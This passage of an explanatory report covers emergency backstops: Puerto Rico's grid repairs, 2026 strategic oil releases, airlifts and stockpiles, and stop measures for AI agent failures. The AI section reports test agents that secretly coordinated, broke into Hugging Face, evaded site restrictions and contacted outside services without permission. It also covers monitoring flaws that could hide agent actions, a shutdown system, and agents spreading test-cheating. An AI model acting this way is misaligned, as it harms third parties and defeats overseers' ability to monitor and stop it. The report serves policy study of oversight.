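But the Virgin Islands had only 55,000 customers and far fewer miles of broken line. By July 2018, FEMA had also committed about $14,500 per customer to restoring power there, nearly seven times as much as in Puerto Rico. The comparison suggests that the damage alone would have left parts of Puerto Rico without power for several months, and that the slow response added weeks or a few months. PREPA's bankruptcy contributed to both the damage and the slow response, because it left the lines in poor condition and gave the utility a reason not to call for crews it might have been unable to pay.

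### What the reconstruction money has achieved

The first repairs were often temporary. GAO reported in October 2019 that federal agencies had provided about $3.9 billion to restore service, some of it for work such as attaching lines to damaged poles. The Puerto Rican government estimated that a full modernization would cost about $30 billion. By October 2020 FEMA had committed about $10 billion, but neither it nor the federal housing department had approved any long-term grid projects, according to HSToday.

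GAO's *Puerto Rico Grid Recovery* (2026) found that federal agencies had by then committed $14.3 billion but paid out only $3.6 billion. Nine large FEMA projects were complete, and 116 were more than three-quarters finished. Only one of 32 substation projects was complete.

Projects have to pass several reviews before construction, including environmental checks that can add months or years. Officials in Puerto Rico told GAO that streetlight repairs, because they were easier to approve, had moved through the process faster than some urgent transmission lines. The money is still paid mostly as reimbursement, so PREPA, whose bankruptcy remained unresolved in March 2026, usually has to find the cash for construction before it can claim it back.

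Trees cause about half of the island's outages. Luma Energy, the private company that has run the power lines since 2021, plans to clear trees from 16,000 miles of them by mid-2027. It cleared 2,793 miles in the 18 months to the end of 2025, including 392 with federal money. At that pace, the whole job would take more than eight years.

### Blackouts since the repairs

Power returned faster after two later blackouts than it did in 2017 because operators had to restart the grid rather than rebuild it. On 31 December 2024, an underground cable failed before dawn and about 1.3 million customers, almost 90% of the total, lost power. Luma had reconnected nearly all of them by the next day. On 16 April 2025, the whole island lost power for almost two days. In its early findings, Luma blamed a faulty protection system and vegetation too close to a transmission line.

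The grid was still short of power in 2026. On 28 July, failures at two plants cut off more than 310,000 customers (García Melazzo, *Generation problems at EcoEléctrica and Aguirre*, 2026). On the afternoon of 11 November, 105,611 customers had no electricity, and Luma was cutting some of them off deliberately because the plants could not meet demand (Noticias en Línea Puerto Rico, *Apagón deja más de 100,000 sin luz*, 2026). *Más apagones, pero de corta duración* (Guillama Capella, 2026) reported that outages had become more frequent but shorter.

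Many households have bought solar panels and batteries to protect themselves from outages. ABC News' *As outages persist, Puerto Rico finds a way* (2026) reports more than 207,000 rooftop solar systems, about 20 times as many as before Maria, nearly all with a battery. Luma can draw on the batteries of almost 115,000 homes when the grid is short of power, and says this prevented or reduced outages more than 60 times between June and mid-November. Poorer families have benefited less, and in January 2026 the US Department of Energy cancelled up to $350 million in solar grants from a programme for low-income and disabled residents.

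On 25 November 2026 Puerto Rico's Supreme Court ruled five to four against Luma's power contract. The court found the contract's extension null, according to a statement by the federal board that oversees the island's finances (FOMB, 2026, *PR Supreme Court decision on LUMA*). Officials have a year to arrange a replacement. The governor wants another private operator, but the board sees no clear plan or successor (Coto, 2026, *Puerto Rico's Supreme Court cancels a key power contract*). Before the ruling, one person GAO interviewed warned that changing operators could take years and slow repairs, while another thought it could work if done in stages.

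## How far do strategic reserves and emergency logistics soften supply shocks?

When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, FEMA's warehouse on the island was nearly empty, and repair crews had to wait for poles and transformers because nobody had stored enough of them. Governments keep strategic reserves of essential goods to avoid such delays in an emergency. The best-known reserves hold oil, and governments drew on them more heavily in 2026 than ever before.

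### How an oil reserve works

A group of oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. It now has 32 members, most of them rich, and coordinates their emergency oil stocks. Members that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A country with net imports of 2 million barrels a day therefore needs at least 180 million barrels.

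According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, member countries meet the 90-day stockholding rule in three ways. The US government owns its reserve, Germany has a separate stockholding agency, and Britain makes oil companies hold a minimum amount. Companies' ordinary commercial stocks also count towards the 90 days, but refineries need some of that oil to keep running, so the rule guarantees less than 90 days of spare oil.

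When a large disruption occurs, IEA staff estimate how much oil supply the market has lost and how much commercial stock and spare production is available to replace it. Member governments then decide whether to act, normally within a couple of days. If they do, they divide the release in proportion to each country's oil use. The IEA says the system is for short-term shortages and is not meant to control prices.

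The United States keeps its emergency crude in salt caverns along the Gulf coast. Workers pump water into the bottom of a cavern, the oil floats up, and pipelines or ships carry it to refineries. The government either sells the oil to the highest bidders or lends it to companies that later return a larger amount. Where companies hold the emergency stock, a government lowers the minimum they must keep. They can then sell the difference, but they don't have to.

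A large oil reserve is of limited use if the oil comes out slowly. Suppose a country with 180 million barrels in storage loses all of its imports, which were 2 million barrels a day, but its pumps and pipelines can deliver only 500,000 barrels a day from the reserve. The reserve would last 360 days, but the country would be short 1.5 million barrels a day from the start.

### The 2026 release

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran largely blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of crude and refined products had passed through the strait each day in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March that flow had fallen by more than 90%, and the IEA (2026) announced that day that its members had agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency reserves. This was more than twice the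 183 million barrels they had released after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The release equalled 20 days of the strait's normal traffic, or about 26 days if we count only crude, as Enerdata does. But the oil could not arrive that quickly. The United States planned to deliver its share, 172 million barrels, over about 120 days, or 1.4 million barrels a day, which was 7% of the lost flow. If every member had kept to the same schedule, the whole release would have supplied 3.3 million barrels a day, about a sixth of the strait's normal traffic.

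The contributions that the IEA (2026) listed later in March totaled 426 million barrels. Of these, 28 million were extra production, mostly from Canada, and 119 million were stocks that companies held under government orders.

Deliveries were much slower than the US plan implied. By 28 August the US reserve had released about 128 million barrels, according to ABC News' *US oil reserve hits 44-year-low amid Iran war, global energy shortage* (2026). That is roughly 850,000 a day since the end of March, when deliveries from the Americas were due to begin. All members together had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is an average of 1.5 million barrels a day since the decision.

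By mid-November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply, according to the IEA figure in Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). The loss averaged 10.6 million barrels a day, less than the strait's normal flow, because some tankers still got through and pipelines carried part of the oil around it. Emergency stocks replaced about a seventh of the loss.

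Lower demand offset about three times as much of the shortfall as emergency stocks did. World demand in the second quarter was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was 3.8 million lower, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Some of this drop was painless, such as drivers switching to electric cars, but much of it came from people who could not get or afford fuel. The world also entered the crisis with unusually full commercial storage. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) put observed global stocks in January at 8.2 billion barrels, the most in almost five years.

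### Prices followed the strait

The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, responded more visibly to news about the strait than to deliveries from the reserves.

| 2026 | Brent, dollars a barrel | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 73.74 | futures |
| July average | 84 | spot |
| August average | 91 | spot |
| September average | 114 | spot |
| October average | 124 | spot |
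| 1 December | 94.79 | futures |

Spot and futures prices are not strictly comparable, because a spot price is for oil delivered soon and a futures price is for oil delivered later. In a shortage, the spot price is usually higher.

Brent prices fell sharply on 15 June because American and Iranian officials had agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Swagath (2026), in *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz*). Nine days later Brent futures reached their lowest level since before the war, as stranded tankers sailed out, according to AsiaOne's *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war* (2026). Yet oil flows through the strait averaged only 4.9 million barrels a day in the second quarter (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Oil disruptions from Iran war to continue through next year, US says*). Traders were evidently responding to the supply they expected.

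The agreement did not hold. Iran attacked tankers again, and the United States renewed its blockade of Iranian exports. Saudi Arabia had been avoiding the strait by sending oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu. The September 2026 edition of the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* reports that attacks on shipping cut Yanbu's exports by about half in August. Attackers later hit the pipeline itself, so the bypass was exposed to the same war as the strait. Brent averaged $124 in October, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*.

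### The wrong kind of oil

By autumn the worst shortage was of diesel. Gulf countries had exported 3.3 million barrels a day of refined products in 2025, and the war had shut more than 3 million barrels a day of the region's refining capacity by mid-March. But 301 million of the 426 million barrels in the members' plans were crude, including all of the American contribution. Crude must be refined into diesel, and refineries elsewhere were already trying to make as much diesel as they could. American diesel prices reached a record in September, and the EIA expected them to stay above $6 a gallon in October, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026).

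President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other countries released more of their own. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel. Five days later the IEA backed a faster release, but analysts and some governments doubted that the 100 million barrels were all new (Abnett and Hansen (2026), in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). The figures support their doubts, because members had planned to contribute 426 million barrels in March and had released about 325 million, leaving about 100 million outstanding.

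IEA members still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks, of which just over 200 million were diesel, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). The IEA lets each country choose between crude and refined products, but those in the European Union must hold at least a third of their stocks as products. Crude is cheaper to store and more flexible, so it is a sensible choice as long as the refineries are working.

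### Countries outside the system

Neither the Philippines nor Vietnam belongs to the IEA, and both suffered early. Motorcyclists were queuing for petrol in Hanoi by 10 March, the day before the release. In the Philippines, which buys most of its oil from the Middle East, diesel rose above 140 pesos a litre.

Released oil can help poor oil-importing countries even if none of it reaches them. A Japanese refinery that gets crude from its own government's reserve does not have to bid for a cargo that a Philippine refinery wants. But the reserve oil goes to whoever is allowed to buy it and pays the most, so a poor importer benefits only through a lower world price. When that price is still too high, people go without fuel. A stock at home would protect a poor country better, but at $70 a barrel, filling a 90-day reserve for a country that imports 400,000 barrels a day would cost about $2.5 billion,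 not including the tanks.

### The position in December 2026

The oil market had started to recover by November. In October, supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and observed stocks rose by 52 million barrels, or about 1.7 million a day. Gulf exports had recovered faster than demand, helped by the naval convoys, bypass routes and ship-to-ship transfers described in the EIA's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook*. Diesel was still scarce. On 1 December Brent futures rose by almost 5%, to $94.79, after Trump said he no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran (EconoTimes, *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices*, 2026).

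The US reserve had shrunk from about 415 million barrels before the war to 270.5 million, according to *US strategic oil reserve sinks to lowest level since 1982* (2026) by Iran's state-run Press TV. Egan (2026) writes in *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* that this raises questions about how the country would respond to another shock. In theory, 270 million barrels would last more than six months at the 1.4 million a day planned in March, but the caverns deliver oil more slowly as they empty, and nobody can drain them completely.

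### How much do releases lower prices?

The effect of a release on price depends on how much buyers cut back and other producers increase output when prices rise. World supply in August was about 100 million barrels a day, so the 1.5 million a day released from reserves added about 1.5%. If a 10% rise in price closes a 1% gap between supply and demand, the price would have been about 15% higher without the release. If the same rise closes a 3% gap, the price would have been only 5% higher. At October's price of $124, the release would have saved buyers between $6 and $19 a barrel.

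In July 2022 the US Treasury used a similar method to estimate that releases by the United States and its partners that year had lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, or about $7 to $18 a barrel.

Such estimates assume that the extra oil reaches consumers. A trader who expects higher prices next month may instead buy reserve oil and store it, which shifts oil from government to private stocks and hardly changes the price. Lutz Kilian and Xiaoqing Zhou (2020) allowed for this in *Does Drawing Down the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* by modelling the world oil market with separate shocks to production, demand, private storage and the reserve. They estimated that past emergency releases had lowered prices only modestly.

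Price changes on the day of an announcement are weaker evidence of a policy's effect for oil than they were for corporate bonds in 2020. The price of American crude fell by a third on 17 January 1991, the day after the United States began bombing Iraqi forces and President George H. W. Bush ordered a release from the reserve. But traders had also just learned that the air attack was succeeding and that Saudi oilfields were safe. The government eventually sold only 17 million barrels, so the release probably explains little of the fall. An announcement can also raise prices if it convinces traders that the shortage is worse than they thought.

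An oil reserve, unlike a central bank's promise to buy bonds without limit, has a known size and maximum flow, so traders can work out how much of a shortage it will leave uncovered. The IEA argues that the mere existence of stocks can prevent panic buying. That is plausible for a brief outage after a hurricane, but much less so when a fifth of the world's oil cannot reach buyers.

### The Berlin airlift

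Emergency transport can replace a blocked route if the need is small enough. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal links between western Germany and West Berlin, a city of more than 2 million people. American and British planners estimated that the city needed at least 4,500 tons of supplies a day, mostly coal and food, and later raised the figure to about 5,600 tons for the winter.

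| Month | Tons flown in per day |
|---|---|
| July 1948 | 2,200 |
| September 1948 | 4,700 |
| November 1948 | 3,800 |
| January 1949 | 5,500 |
| April 1949 | 7,800 |

The Berlin airlift delivered only half of the required minimum of 4,500 tons a day in its first full month. West Berlin got through the summer because it started with about 36 days of food and 45 days of coal, which gave the air forces time to bring in larger planes and build another airport. A C-54 transport carried about 10 tons, so meeting the minimum required 450 landings a day, or roughly one every three minutes. Fog reduced deliveries in November, and a mild winter kept the coal shortage from getting worse.

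The minimum was also so low that households had electricity for only a few hours a day, and many factories cut production or closed. The historian William Stivers has shown that West Berliners continued to get large amounts of goods from the surrounding Soviet zone, so the airlift tonnage figures understate what the city consumed. Still, by spring the planes were carrying more than the minimum, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

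No airlift could replace the oil shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. The Berlin Airlift's original target of 4,500 tons a day is the weight of about 30,000 barrels of oil, and the strait carried more than 600 times as much each day.

### Masks and ventilators in 2020

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's store of emergency medical supplies, distributed about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and replaced few of them. Its managers had a limited budget and gave priority to drugs and vaccines that no ordinary market would supply, such as those against anthrax and smallpox. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million unexpired N95 masks. Health officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic. At that rate, the stock would have lasted about 30 hours. More than 2,000 of the stockpile's ventilators were also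 out of use because a maintenance contract had lapsed.

The government could not quickly refill the stockpile from abroad because every country wanted masks, including China, the largest producer. In late March it started paying to fly medical goods in from Asia, which took days instead of the usual weeks by sea. But the planes could carry only what factories had already made. By early May the flights had brought in 768,000 N95 masks, while ordinary federal purchases had supplied about 85 million, The Washington Post reported. The flights did bring large quantities of gloves and gowns, though many would have arrived later anyway.

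A larger mask reserve would have helped a great deal. Even 300 million masks, less than a tenth of the estimated need, would have lasted a month at full use and longer with rationing. Companies needed several months to expand production, so a month's supply would have shortened the worst of the shortage but not eliminated it.

### Infant formula in 2022

In February 2022 Abbott recalled powdered infant formula and closed its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, after inspectors investigated bacterial infections in babies. Abbott sold about 40% of the country's formula. High tariffs and strict labelling rules kept most foreign brands out, so few other suppliers could fill the gap. By May many shops had run out.

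The federal government had no reserve of infant formula to release. On 18 May President Biden announced that the government would fly formula in from abroad, and regulators relaxed the import rules. The first plane landed four days later with about 35 tons of formula for babies who cannot tolerate cow's milk protein. By late July some 55 flights had brought in enough for roughly 60 million bottles, which would feed 2 million babies for about a week at four bottles a day.

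The flights delivered a week's supply over two months, which did little for the general shortage. They were more useful for babies with severe allergies or metabolic disorders, because the Sturgis factory had made a large share of their formula and there are few such babies. A single plane could carry weeks of supplies for thousands of them. The government could help them this quickly only because European factories already made suitable products and had some to spare.

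### Goods that nobody stores

Oil is unusually easy to stockpile. It keeps for decades underground, millions of customers use it, and most refineries can process several kinds. Infant formula expires after a year or two, so a reserve would have to sell and replace its stock continually. Large power transformers keep well, but many are built to order for one substation, and a replacement can take two years or more. A utility can store a spare for its most important site, though the spare may not fit anywhere else.

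For such goods, a second factory or a design that several customers can share often helps more than a stockpile. The 2022 flights relied on existing European factories, and regulators could have approved those factories' products before the shortage. The oil reserve gave convoys and new routes time to restart the trade. When only one factory makes a product and nobody has stored it, there is nothing to airlift until the factory reopens.

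## What emergency measures exist for failures among AI agents?

AI agents can fail by doing things nobody wanted. The emergency measures are then to stop the agents, reverse what they did and repair any damage that remains, whereas backstops for banks, power grids and fuel supplies provide something that has run short. Two failures of ordinary software show that repairing the damage can be much harder than stopping the software.

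### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official report, by staff of the federal futures and securities regulators, describes how automated traders sped up the fall.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, the program would increase its sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute, even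 if no new buyer had appeared.

The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers calculated that the next trades would move the price too far and automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the rest as prices rose. Since the program kept selling, the pause evidently helped by giving buyers time to return.

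The pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling because the firms that normally traded them had withdrawn, and a few sold for a penny. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash, but they let less extreme trades stand, including sales at half price.

Regulators later introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares, which also apply when an AI agent is trading. But these pauses can make funds harder to value, as they did on 24 August 2015, when exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds.

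### CrowdStrike in 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already been affected.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Most of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Staff had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file by hand, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours of work. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

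The exchanges could reverse trades because they held the records and had authority over everyone who traded. CrowdStrike controlled its update but not its customers' computers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test measured how well the agents could attack software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages and cooperated. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

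OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an internal service fails |
| 8 July | Repairs erase the messages, but agents start exchanging new ones |
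| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The agents therefore had 11 days between resuming their messages and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The July investigators did not know how important the messages seen in May were. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

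OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the tests, because the agents depended on models running on its own computers. It also locked away the research model that had driven most of the attack. Stopping the agents did not undo the damage, because they had already taken passwords and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some of that data to a public page.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis covering 7 to 13 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days after the alert, but some other disclosures took much longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June,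 and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

### What a company can stop

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause over safety concerns. OpenAI also adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

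Less than a month later, on 20 September, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Either OpenAI had not classed the alert as one of the most severe, or staff did not follow the 30-minute rule.

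OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at its tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it fell slightly short of the company's standard (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

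In November the company described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop.
2. The job asks for more output from the model, as it must do to continue.
3. The computers running the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse.

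The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, which are all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the services it sells to customers.

If this system had worked on 20 September, OpenAI could have stopped the run in under 19 minutes instead of almost three hours. It would have made little difference in July, when 11 days passed before anyone gave an order to stop. Detecting a failure therefore matters more than cutting the last few seconds from a shutdown. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its main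 safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the fixes.

Stopping a model also becomes riskier once people rely on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, use by staff and release to the public. In research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Models that staff use can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's own code, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes. Stopping a test loses the company some research time, but stopping an agent halfway through changing a payment system could break the system. An ordinary program that an agent has started on another computer may also keep running after the model stops.

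### What governments can order

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue if it does not comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how quickly it can use them.

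The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so the power to withdraw a model would probably not have covered it. A recall also cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. They normally have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not give officials the power to switch off a model.

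Congress has passed no AI equivalent of the financial rescue powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that have not become law. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
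- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the agents' messages in May, though OpenAI's own staff saw some of them and did not understand them.

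Senator John Kennedy planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", but in September Congress had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Meanwhile, the White House has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues suggest that the Trump administration already requires something like approval before release, though no law sets out the procedure.

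### One operator or many

Who can stop a group of agents depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three situations. If one organization runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organizations run agents on a shared platform, none can control the others' agents, but they can agree on common rules. On the open internet, agents interact with no central authority, and nobody is responsible for some of the risks.

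The 2010 futures market resembled a shared platform. Hundreds of firms ran their own trading programs, but all had accepted the exchange's rules, so it could stop them at once. The July incident was simpler for OpenAI because it ran all the agents, but it was not simpler for Hugging Face. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked, but nobody had yet traced the attack to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI itself contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. When nobody knows who operates a group of agents, the victim cannot ask the operator to stop them.

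| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Used in a real failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a market and cancelling trades | exists | yes, in 2010 |
| A company stopping its own agents by hand | exists | yes, in July and September 2026, both times late |
| OpenAI's 35-second stop | exists | no publicly known emergency use |
| EU order to restrict or withdraw a model | exists | no publicly known use |
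| US regulator with power to block a model | proposed | no |
| Joint stop of agents run by many companies | no general system exists | nobody has tested one |

A joint stop would need a list of who runs which agents, someone with the authority to order it, and a way to check that everyone has complied. Suppose 50 companies each run 200 agents that are disrupting one another's work. If 45 companies stop theirs within an hour, 1,000 agents will still be running, and the companies that stopped may lose business to the other five. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the foundations that such controls still lack.

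Platforms can block agents they don't run. Amazon, for example, was blocking Meta's shopping agent in September 2026, according to TechSpot. A cloud company can also shut down rented computers running an open-weight model. But each measure protects only one platform or removes only one group of agents, and a block based on how agents behave may also shut out harmless ones that people depend on.

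## Would backstops for AI agents work as they have for banks and grids?

Existing backstops could repair much of the damage from a failure among AI agents, but most would not stop the agents. For example, if trading agents start a run on a sound bank, the central bank can lend to that bank as in any other run, but the agents would carry on selling.

### Help from outside the failing system

The optimistic case is that most harm from AI agents would reach people as lost money, outages or shortages, which central banks, grid operators and relief agencies already handle, whatever the cause. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes existing institutions as an important source of stability but says they need serious reform, and it calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks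 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments can improve resilience without extraordinary powers over new technology.

A company can also keep a clean copy of an agent and restart it on other computers at little cost, and unlike reserves of money or oil, the copies never run out. But a clean copy has the same weaknesses as the original, so it will fail again if the cause of the failure is still there.

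A backstop also has to be independent of the system it supports, and AI may weaken that independence. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Jón Danielsson expects most financial authorities to end up using the same few models as the firms they supervise. If a shared model misses a danger, the bank and its supervisor will both miss it. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), Adrian of the International Monetary Fund recommends planning for outages that hit many institutions at once and warns against policies that favour a small set of approved AI providers.

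Some failures among AI agents don't create a shortage that a backstop could fill. Lewis Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can cause a shortage that a loan or a stockpile relieves. But if landlords' pricing agents collude, they can keep rents high without causing a shortage or leading anyone to declare an emergency.

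### Time to decide

Officials had about three days to deal with Silicon Valley Bank, mostly over a weekend. Danielsson expects that in a crisis among AI agents, the agents would react within seconds and funding would drain within minutes or hours, while official help would take days or weeks.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that AI could make markets calmer on most days but more dangerous on the worst ones. When a shock looks minor, AI systems that manage banks' money will hold their assets or buy more, which absorbs the shock. When a crisis looks likely, each system will try to sell before the others. The systems are likely to reach the same conclusion at the same time because they learn from similar data and come from a few suppliers.

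However, the exchanges and banks that agents use can slow them down, as the five-second pause in trading did in 2010. A bank could hold unusually large transfers overnight, which would give officials until morning to respond. The hold would also delay honest payments, and agents that expected it would have a reason to withdraw earlier.

### Authority and reach

Banks need a licence and every large grid has an operator, so officials know whom to call in a crisis. But nobody may know who runs an AI agent on the open internet. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running agent an identifier that can link it to a responsible person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The name of that person or company could stay private until someone entitled to see it asked.

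They also suggest that websites give agents a separate entrance, or "agent channel". A shop could close this channel during an emergency and keep serving people. Both ideas depend on wide adoption, and an agent can write an ordinary program that uses the normal entrance.

Downloaded models are the hardest case, because no developer can switch them off and an operator abroad may ignore an order. Officials could still ask payment companies and cloud providers to refuse agents without an identifier. That would cut off an agent that needs to spend money or rent computers, but not one that spreads false reports from its owner's computer.

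### Undoing what agents did

Chan and colleagues also propose "rollbacks", which void or reverse an agent's actions. Banks already do this with fraudulent payments, and the stock exchanges did it after the flash crash. A reversal has to come before other people act on the transaction. A merchant who has shipped the goods loses money if the buyer's agent then cancels, and merchants who cannot tell which orders will stand may refuse to sell to agents.

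A rollback can't retrieve leaked medical records or heal someone a robot has injured. Compensation can help the victims, but it doesn't limit the damage the way a loan stops a fire sale.

Rollbacks create moral hazard too. If users can reverse any mistake for free, they have less reason to watch their agents, and developers have less reason to build good controls. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay a premium or part of each loss. A small charge should work reasonably well for a company that makes many mistakes, but it will hardly influence one that expects to need a rollback once in ten years.

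### The cost of stopping agents

Stopping the agents may do more harm than letting them run. Danielsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability* that an exchange can suspend trading, but nobody can simply switch off AI that other systems depend on. The problem is likely to grow. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks.

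In 2021 Texas cut power to some customers to save the rest of its grid. Companies could similarly plan to stop agents that write advertisements before those that schedule ambulances. But the developer of a model may not know which of its customers' agents do essential work, so the customers would have to mark them beforehand. Customers would also need staff who could take over the agents' work, and those staff lose practice as the agents improve.

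### How cheating spreads between agents

Stopping a few agents early is much less disruptive than stopping all of them late, provided that the failure has not already spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how agents copy one another's cheating. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete. They could still cheat, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass.

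Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated in teams after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted.

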